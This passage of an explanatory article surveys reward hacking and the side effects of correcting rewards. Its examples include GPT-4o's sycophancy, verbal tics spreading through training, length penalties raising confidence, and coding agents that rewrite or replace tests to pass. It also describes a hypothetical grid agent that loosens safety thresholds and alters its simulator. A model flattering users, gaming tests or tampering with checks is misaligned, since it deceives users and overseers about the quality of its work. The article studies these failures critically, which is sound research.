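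Later work has tried a less demanding standard. *Correlated Proxies* compares the trained agent with a reference policy, and counts a proxy as hacked only if optimising it produces a worse true return than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference. This guarantee covers only the total return, so one objective could still get worse if the others made up for it.

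*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reward hacking arises because a reward function compresses many human aims into one number. Different behaviours receive the same score, as a sound proof and a fabricated one might, and stronger training pushes the agent towards whichever is easier to produce. This hypothesis organises other people's findings, so it doesn't establish how often a particular correction will fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, in its model, tolerating any error in a proxy, however small, allows for a catastrophic proxy. The paper calls the catastrophic proxy in its proof "not particularly natural" and predicts that most natural proxies that meet a strict standard will be well aligned.

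### When one shortcut replaces another

Penalising a specific bad behaviour can also run into what the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the reference site Arbital, describes an agent that ranks behaviour X highest and a designer who adds a penalty meant to rule X out. The agent's next-best option may be a very similar behaviour, X′, that doesn't trigger the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the reason to expect this: the agent chose X because it scored highly, so close variants probably score highly too.

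Krcah's evolved creatures fit this description. When he stopped rewarding tall towers that stood still, he got tall poles that fell over. The argument doesn't establish whether such a variant exists in a given case, but a designer can partly check. Suppose the delivery robot that throws parcels over the fence once the scanner has registered them receives 1 for a scan, minus a small amount for the time each method takes, and the penalty for any forbidden method is 0.5.

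| Behaviour | Original score | Throwing penalised | Throwing and bins penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the parcel over the fence | **0.95** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Drop it in the recycling bin | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.40 |
| Hand it to the customer | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

The first correction moves the failure from the fence to the bin, and the second one works. A correction leads to a new failure only if some unintended behaviour still scores above the intended one, either because the penalty doesn't apply to it or because its reward outweighs the penalty. If the robot could also leave parcels in a flower bed for a score of 0.85, the designer would have to make a third correction, but could ignore the flower bed if it scored 0.75. The agent also has to find the unintended behaviour during training, as the CoastRunners boat found its lagoon.

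A penalty can make this worse if it also applies to the intended behaviour. Suppose the robot detects throwing with a motion sensor, and 30% of careful handovers also set it off. Handing over a parcel is then worth only 0.65 on average, so the flower bed, at 0.75, becomes the best option even though it was harmless before.

Calling the next failure the "nearest" one makes a further assumption. The agent takes the highest-scoring behaviour that remains, which will resemble the blocked one only if similar behaviours earn similar scores. For example, dropping a parcel in a bin is not much like throwing it over a fence, but both may score highly. A designer who checks only close variants of the last failure may therefore miss the next one.

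Several of the corrections that worked in the evolution experiments removed the advantage of a whole family of behaviours. For instance, once food and poison came in random order, no fixed pattern of responses could do well. Potential-based shaping likewise removes the advantage of riding in loops, including a figure of eight, which a penalty for riding in circles would miss.

How much repeated corrections can achieve therefore depends on how many unintended ways to earn high reward remain available to the agent. An arm that can only press a button or bump into a box has few. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable agent in a complex environment has too many to list. They accept that a designer can usually patch any failure after identifying it, and write that "no single bad outcome is inevitable". In their hypothetical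 example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Because most outages come from protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could forbid both changes, but would still have to anticipate every other trick.

They support this with a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe reward function must contain. In the simplest version, each possible outcome has a small chance of being acceptable and a small chance of being achievable, and the bound is

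$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{achievable}}}\; D(v \,\|\, p_{\text{acceptable}})$$

where *v* is how often the agent's result must be acceptable and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *v* lies above the rate that chance would give. The first factor is there because the reward function has to identify enough acceptable outcomes that at least one is likely to be achievable.

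The bound is very sensitive to its inputs. If 1% of outcomes are acceptable, one in a billion outcomes is achievable and the agent must succeed half the time, *D* is about 2.3 and the bound is 2.3 billion bits. That is less than 300 megabytes, which is a modest amount of data but a lot of human judgement. Marklund and colleagues reach an impossible figure by supposing that specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

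The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is acceptable reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences aren't like that, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes that are all equally good, and argue that the bound stays about as large if similar outcomes tend to be achievable together. The strength of their conclusion depends heavily on how large the bound remains under more realistic kinds of generalisation, which they leave to future work.

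Their other main result supports penalising the agent during training for moving away from a harmless starting policy. With this penalty, under mild conditions, optimising some imperfect proxy to some degree does better than keeping the starting policy. The theorem shows only that such a combination of proxy and optimisation strength exists, so a designer would still have to find it by experiment. Limiting the agent this way also gives up whatever a stronger agent could have achieved with the right reward.

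## What happened when the rewards of chatbots were changed?

A chatbot's reward usually combines several signals, and its developer has to weight them, much as Rudin and colleagues weighted the nine terms for their walking robot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT by fine-tuning a base model on examples of ideal answers, then using reinforcement learning. The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI writes that the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the model's behaviour, though it gives no weights.

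Training of this kind normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one that Marklund and colleagues support. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, *R* is the total reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If one answer earns *d* more reward than another, training multiplies the odds of producing it rather than the other by *e*^(*d*/β). The mix of answers therefore shifts smoothly, though it can shift quickly, as the reward weights change, whereas the delivery robot jumped from one policy to another.

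### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and mathematics. The update also made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

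The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

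In an invented example of how this can happen, somebody asks a model about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The starting model gives each half the time, the primary signal scores the candid answer 1 point higher, and β is 0.2. Three changes each bring some benefit elsewhere but favour the flattering answer by 0.4 points.

| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Candid answers | Flattering answers |
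|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 95% | 5% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| All three | −0.2 | 27% | 73% |

Someone testing the changes one at a time would see flattery rise from 1% to 5%, and might well accept that in return for the benefit. The example simplifies by treating all three changes as reward terms. Memory, for instance, affects what the model knows about the user. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

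OpenAI calls this explanation its "early assessment", and it hasn't published an experiment that adds or removes the changes one by one. The rollback doesn't show which change caused the flattery either, because it reversed all of them at once. The explanation is plausible, but we don't know how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The new model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests that could affect the release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so this one relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. Users who enjoyed being flattered would have raised both the test results and the reward. Some expert testers said that the model's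 behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The remedies in its longer post mostly concern testing and release decisions. OpenAI does not say in the post whether it stopped using the thumbs signal as a reward.

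### From flattery to complaints of coldness

In its first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had explained more briefly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let users choose from several default personalities.

OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In preliminary tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself and doesn't say whether it used a different scoring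 method from the one in training. If it used the same one, some of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy the scoring method rather than becoming less sycophantic.

Users soon complained that GPT-5 felt too cold, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported. The new penalty on flattery may have removed the warmth as well, but several other things had also changed. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) lists complaints about shorter answers, slower responses and tighter limits on use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system for switching between models had broken on launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". GPT-5 was also a different model from GPT-4o. No published test compares GPT-5 with a version trained without the sycophancy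 score, so we can't tell whether the correction made it cold.

OpenAI responded within days. Altman said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and on 15 August the company announced a warmer GPT-5 that would add small touches like "Good question". In the announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If so, warmth and flattery are at least partly separable. The warmer version also drew a backlash, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

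More changes of tone followed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes that model as "warmer by default", and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several later adjustments.

| Date | Change | How OpenAI says it made the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update, later withdrawn for flattery | Added a reward signal, among other changes |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, with less flattery | Used a sycophancy score as a reward signal |
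| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 made warmer | Not stated |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1, warmer by default | Not stated |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant made more conversational | System prompt |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant made more measured | Not stated |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats and dead ends | Not stated |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant made less prone to teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Not stated |
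| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant given fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | Not stated |

Only the first two rows describe a change to the reward. The January entry is a change to the product, because a new system prompt does not change the trained model. The remaining entries could be either kind of change. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than further training, so it had reasons to use both.

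Some of these changes look like corrections to earlier corrections. GPT-5.2 Instant became more conversational in January and more measured 19 days later. OpenAI says it then reduced refusals and moralising in GPT-5.3 Instant because users had found GPT-5.2 Instant overly cautious or preachy. But users' tastes differ, so some would have complained about any single tone. The sequence shows that OpenAI struggled to find a tone that suited everyone, but it is much weaker evidence that successive reward changes caused the difficulty.

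### How creature words spread

The reward for Nerdy, a personality that ChatGPT users could choose, had an unintended effect. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed some "goblins" and "gremlins" asked it to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not especially alarmed at the time.

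The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the cause was the personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language. To check the training, OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with either word.

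The designers wanted the model to be playful, and creature metaphors were one way to do this that happened to score well, which is an ordinary proxy failure. The spread to other users is more surprising, because OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. When the company tracked creature words during training, mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the rate had tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy answers, it would have roughly tripled from 0.03% to 0.09% of other answers. The habit would still be rare outside the personality, but ChatGPT gives so many answers that people would notice it.

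OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
5. The model then produces the word even more readily.

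The habit could therefore spread in two ways. The same network writes answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, so rewarding one kind can directly change the other. Answers reused as training data can also carry the habit into later training, where the original reward no longer matters. OpenAI has evidence consistent with both. The words became more common outside the Nerdy personality during reinforcement learning, and many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained them. OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed.

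In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less often. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured these words and filtered out data that contained them. It had also found that the verbal tics included "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces an instruction that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding tool, which bans mentioning these creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who want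 to turn the instruction off.

This case is better documented than the flattery one, because OpenAI compared answers to the same task and traced the words through training. It was also unusually easy to investigate, since anyone can search for "goblin". A slight tendency to agree with the user has no keyword and is harder to filter out of the training data. The two episodes may be connected. OpenAI had offered a choice of personalities as part of its response to the flattery, and it introduced Nerdy as one of the options later that year, although it doesn't say that it created Nerdy for that reason.

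### What happens when designers correct for length

Writing long answers is another habit that chatbots pick up from their rewards. People often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, and a reward model can learn to favour length even when the extra words add nothing. Reward models can develop similar biases towards other features of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five of these biases and measures them with simple counts, such as the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks or pieces of bold text.

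Correcting the length of a chatbot's answers can have side effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had changed the reward or why the flags increased, so this is only weak evidence of a side effect.

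Lamparth and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 600 steps with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$R = R_{\text{model}} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, each with a different random seed. At λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens.

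| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty raised |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | No change | No change |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
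| Sycophantic changes of answer | No significant change | No significant change |

The fifth row gives the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance. The penalty shortened answers by about a sixth, as intended, but the model also became slightly more confident while getting far fewer open questions right. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

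Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, a model that can no longer gain reward from length shifts to another feature that the reward model scores highly, in this case confidence. They also point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which suggests a simpler explanation. A model penalised for length may drop phrases such as "I'm not certain" to shorten its answers, and would sound more confident even if the reward model gave no extra credit for confidence. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, somebody who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model, though, and the effect could be weaker in larger systems.

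In the training experiment, the penalty on length did not significantly increase sycophancy, although there was some reason to expect that it would. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts, so a penalty on length might have encouraged the model to agree with people. Suppressing one feature doesn't necessarily increase another, even when the two are negatively correlated.

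Designers often check a correction by applying the new reward model to a fixed collection of answers. If they estimate how strongly the reward depends on length in that collection and subtract that amount, the dependence they measure there will necessarily be zero. But a chatbot trained on the corrected reward will write different answers, and in those the reward may still depend on length, or depend more heavily on something else.

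Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed collection can always reveal this, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. Their proof uses four starting models with the same corrected reward, and therefore identical test results. After training, the first improves without shifting towards another bias, the second improves but does shift, the third shifts and gets worse, and the fourth gets worse without shifting. The results differ because the starting model affects which answers training makes common.

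They also re-tested a published correction that estimates the effect of length with a smooth curve, using five reward models that each had to pick the best of several answers to a question. On a standard set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different questions, which the reward models never have to choose between. Within questions, four of the five now favoured shorter answers, and for three of these the correlation was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. With length taken into account, two reward models chose worse answers on the standard prompts and two others chose better ones. In mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

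Other corrections have done better. *Reward Bias Substitution* also re-tests a method that finds and removes the direction in a reward model's internal signals that represents a bias, and the method still improved results for four of the five reward models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to fit the relation between length and reward, which need not be linear. It reports better results on several benchmarks, both when the corrected reward model picks the best of several answers and when it chooses examples for further training. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), however, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after a correction in one case, and did not change significantly in several others. Some correlation is expected if longer answers are sometimes better, but a correction for length should not normally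 increase it.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. They found that true quality fell in at least one setting in five of these works, including two where the fall appeared only in their own re-tests. Another 12 reported better answers from the optimised model but too little about other biases, and the remaining 13 did not measure how the correction affected answer quality. Many of these 25 corrections may have worked, but their published results can't rule out that a different bias grew.

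Correcting several biases together leaves fewer known features for a model to exploit. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this for biases that include length, formatting and emoji. One of its tests uses pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favours long, heavily formatted answers would fail this test. But all three benchmarks it uses to evaluate reward models consist of ready-made pairs, so a designer can't learn from a good score what a chatbot will write after training on the corrected reward.

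## What happens when language-model agents get partial credit or penalties?

A language-model agent uses tools, such as a search engine or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. If the task is to write code, the designer may not need a reward model, because a program can run the code against a set of tests and award 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Unlike a learned reward model, which may favor long or confident answers, this reward depends only on the test results. On a hard task, though, so few attempts may pass that training stalls. Designers add partial credit so that the agent can keep learning, and penalties when it finds ways to pass the tests without doing the task.

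### Why a pass-or-fail reward stalls

Developers train many of these agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the AI company DeepSeek. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the others. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

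where *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*. Training makes an attempt more likely if its relative score, *A*ᵢ, is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a group of eight attempts, a pass-or-fail reward gives these relative scores:

| Result of the eight attempts | Each pass | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | – | 0 |
| One passes | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Four pass | +1 | −1 |
| Seven pass | +0.38 | −2.65 |
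| All pass | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts in a group fail, every attempt's reward equals the group average, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups, and one that solves it 1% of the time will do so in 92%. The algorithm also has nothing to learn from when a task is so easy that every attempt passes.

Training can still work when a high share of groups are empty. Verma nearly cancelled a run on competition mathematics because 70% of its training steps showed zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the rest. Designers can also discard groups in which every attempt earns the same reward and generate new ones. This takes extra computing, and it can't help with a task the model never solves.

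Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores, so the algorithm can compare them even when all eight attempts in a group fail. But because it divides by the standard deviation, setting the credit low doesn't keep its influence small in such a group. If one of the eight failures earns 0.05 for running the tests and the others earn nothing, its relative score is +2.65, exactly what a lone correct solution would get. Some later versions of the algorithm leave out the division, so small credits have only a small effect.

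### A coding agent that kept busy

Verma's book is one person's self-published account of training fairly small models, so its results call for some caution. In one project, a 14-billion-parameter model tried to fix about 280 real bugs from public code repositories by running commands in a sandbox. It received a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed. Almost every attempt failed, and within 30 training steps the model's output had shrunk to about four tokens.

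After changing the algorithm to limit such collapses, Verma added partial credit for the length of the output, the number of commands run, the text those commands produced and changes to the code. Scores within a group now differed, and the final version trained for 146 steps without collapsing. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the highest rewards still came from the same bugs as before. Verma concludes that the extra terms rewarded the model for looking busy, with more edits and test runs, and didn't teach it to repair anything.

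This partial credit clearly failed to produce repairs, but it is less clear that the model learned to seek it. The average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. If the model was learning to collect credit for activity, its average should have risen, unless it was already collecting most of that credit by step 16. Verma also blames the model's size, the small number of bugs and the use of one final score for about ten turns of work. According to the account, each version changed one thing, but the version that introduced partial credit also changed how the algorithm averaged its errors, and the final version changed several settings at once.

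### A search agent and the correctness gate

In another project, Verma trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main reward was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Verma then added a reward for grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supports the answer, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. The total was a weighted sum, like the reward for Rudin and colleagues' walking robot.

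At step 500 the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%, even though grounding was about 88%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the answer-length limit was too tight and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

In a weighted sum, the agent collects the reward for grounding whether or not its answer is right. Verma's replacement was a correctness gate, which multiplies the behaviour terms by a number that depends on F1:

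$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *B* is the weighted total of the behaviour terms. The multiplier is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

The effect appears in a hypothetical comparison between one policy that focuses on answering correctly and another that focuses on finding supporting text. Each answer is either fully right or fully wrong, and the only behaviour term is grounding, with a weight of 0.5.

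| Policy | Right answers | Average grounding | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrates on the answer | 40% | 0.4 | 0.60 | **0.46** |
| Concentrates on support | 30% | 0.9 | **0.75** | 0.40 |

The gate makes a badly chosen weight much less dangerous, but the weights still matter. In this example, the sum favours the less accurate policy once the weight on grounding exceeds 0.2, and the gated reward does so once that weight exceeds about 1.24. Verma therefore goes too far in arguing that the gate removes the problem, while changing the weights of a sum only moves it.

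When Verma later removed only the gate from the full method, training did not collapse, but the results were worse. The gate therefore seems to have helped, but the weighted sum was probably not the whole cause of the earlier collapse. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not worked out why they differ.

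Dropping the behaviour terms and rewarding F1 alone didn't work either. The agent made many pointless searches and training collapsed. Scaling every term to the same variance also did worse than the gate, because a correct answer then had no more influence than avoiding a repeated query. The agent was also running out of turns on questions that needed several searches, a problem unrelated to the reward. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points.

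The gate switches off penalties as well as rewards when an answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after fifty searches scores the same 0 as a wrong answer after one. It also works only if the agent is right fairly often. If Verma had given the bug-fixing agent partial credit only when the tests passed, nearly all its attempts would have scored 0 again, and progress would have stalled as before.

Verma therefore suggests applying some terms at all times, such as penalties for unsafe or malformed actions, and keeping the gate for extras such as speed. Credit for progress would depend on a program that checks the result. For instance, an agent filling in a web form would earn credit when the fields contain the right values, but not for clicking on them. Unlike potential-based shaping, this kind of credit doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so the accuracy of the check matters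 a great deal.

### What penalties did in a test of cheating

Partial credit is meant for agents that earn too little reward. A coding agent can also earn full reward dishonestly if it can change the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving models an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. The model receives and returns two files, one for its answer and one containing the test. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target number or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The model earns the reward by passing the test, and the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

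They tried several corrections on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model did not learn to cheat when they trained it directly on the puzzle. But when they first trained it to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, later reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate above 96%.

| Correction | Cheating | Puzzles truly solved |
|---|---|---|
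| Penalty for detected cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction against any tricks | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Telling the model to use the loophole in training, then removing that instruction | Nearly none after removal | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Removing the cheating examples before any training | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

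Khalifa and colleagues don't explain why the strict instruction was so damaging. Group-relative scoring may explain why the model didn't recover. Once it had almost stopped both cheating and solving puzzles, nearly all its attempts failed the test, so comparing attempts within a group gave it little to learn from.

The penalty also reduced cheating on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model's cheating rate fell from 0.38 without a penalty to 0.15 with the largest one, still above the original model's 0.03. On harder problems from LeetCode, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. Each rate is the share of solutions passing the visible tests that another language model judged to be cheating. Its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with those of people.

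Penalizing tampering with the puzzle files also reduced cheating on HumanEval, which mostly meant writing the expected answers into the code. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument might have led a designer to expect an increase instead. The most likely reason for the drop is that a model that cheats less during training gets less practice at cheating in general.

### Why a penalty can leave cheating worthwhile

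The experiment subtracted a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from a cheating attempt's reward of 1. Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned 0.25, more than the 0 for an honest failure. Under group-relative scoring, whether that difference is enough to reinforce cheating depends on the rewards of the other attempts in the group. The table leaves out a small additional reward for correct formatting.

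| Group of eight | Relative score of a cheat, no penalty | Relative score of a cheat, penalty of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, four cheats | 0 | −1 |
| Two cheats, six honest failures | +1.73 | +1.73 |

The penalty makes the correct answers stand out in the first group but changes nothing in the second, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. A penalty that leaves cheating with a higher reward than honest failure therefore works only where the model sometimes succeeds honestly. Qwen could solve many of the arithmetic puzzles, so plenty of its groups were of the first kind.

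In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, but they weren't instructed to.

Many early attempts rewrote the tests, but the model's own program failed the new tests too. After about ten training steps, both models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they began cheating successfully by replacing the tests with commands that only printed a message. The same pattern appeared in five repeated runs of each model.

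This rebound happened at a stage with no penalty, and Wu and Tang attribute it to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. To test this, they gave the models easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer, went back to it. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to cheating. This second test is good evidence because it changed the supply of honest reward without changing the problems.

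Wu and Tang then compared several penalties. One relied on another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, to judge whether an attempt exploited the tests. Two others used a "shortcut score" based on the trained model's internal activity. To build the score, they compared that activity on pairs of sentences, one about exploiting a measure and the other about doing the job properly, and measured attempts against the average difference. Attempts with above-average scores lost reward, either by subtraction or by multiplication.

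| Training | Phi: cheating | Phi: problems solved | Llama: cheating | Llama: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut penalty, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from the judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut penalty, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

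The researchers measured cheating on new problems with editable tests, and honest performance with the tests locked. Every penalty reduced cheating and improved honest performance, with no sign of the collapse that followed the strict instruction in Countdown-Code.

Wu and Tang say multiplication worked better than subtraction because it penalizes high-reward attempts most. A simpler reason may be that, at the strength they used, only multiplication made cheating less rewarding than honest failure. For example, a successful cheat with a shortcut score one standard deviation above the average earns 3.5 before the penalty. Subtraction lowers that to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for a program that compiles and honestly fails, while multiplication lowers it to about −1.6. At half that strength, multiplication leaves the cheat with about 0.9, again more than honest failure, and Phi still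 cheated 84.0% of the time.

Locking the tests did better than any penalty, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler than their method. They left the tests open to study cheating. A penalty is more useful for a loophole that the designer can't close or doesn't know about, but then the designer needs a way to notice when the agent uses it.

### How large a penalty has to be

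No detector catches everything. Suppose a cheat escapes notice with probability *p* and earns 1, a detected cheat loses *c*, and an honest failure earns 0. Cheating is worse than failing honestly only if

$$p - (1-p)\,c < 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The penalty must exceed 0.25 if 20% of cheats escape detection, and 4 if 80% do. When a detected cheat and an honest failure score the same, *c* is 0, and cheating scores higher on average than failing honestly whenever there is any chance of escape. This was the case in the early steps of Wu and Tang's experiment, where a failed attempt to rewrite the tests scored the same as an honest failure.

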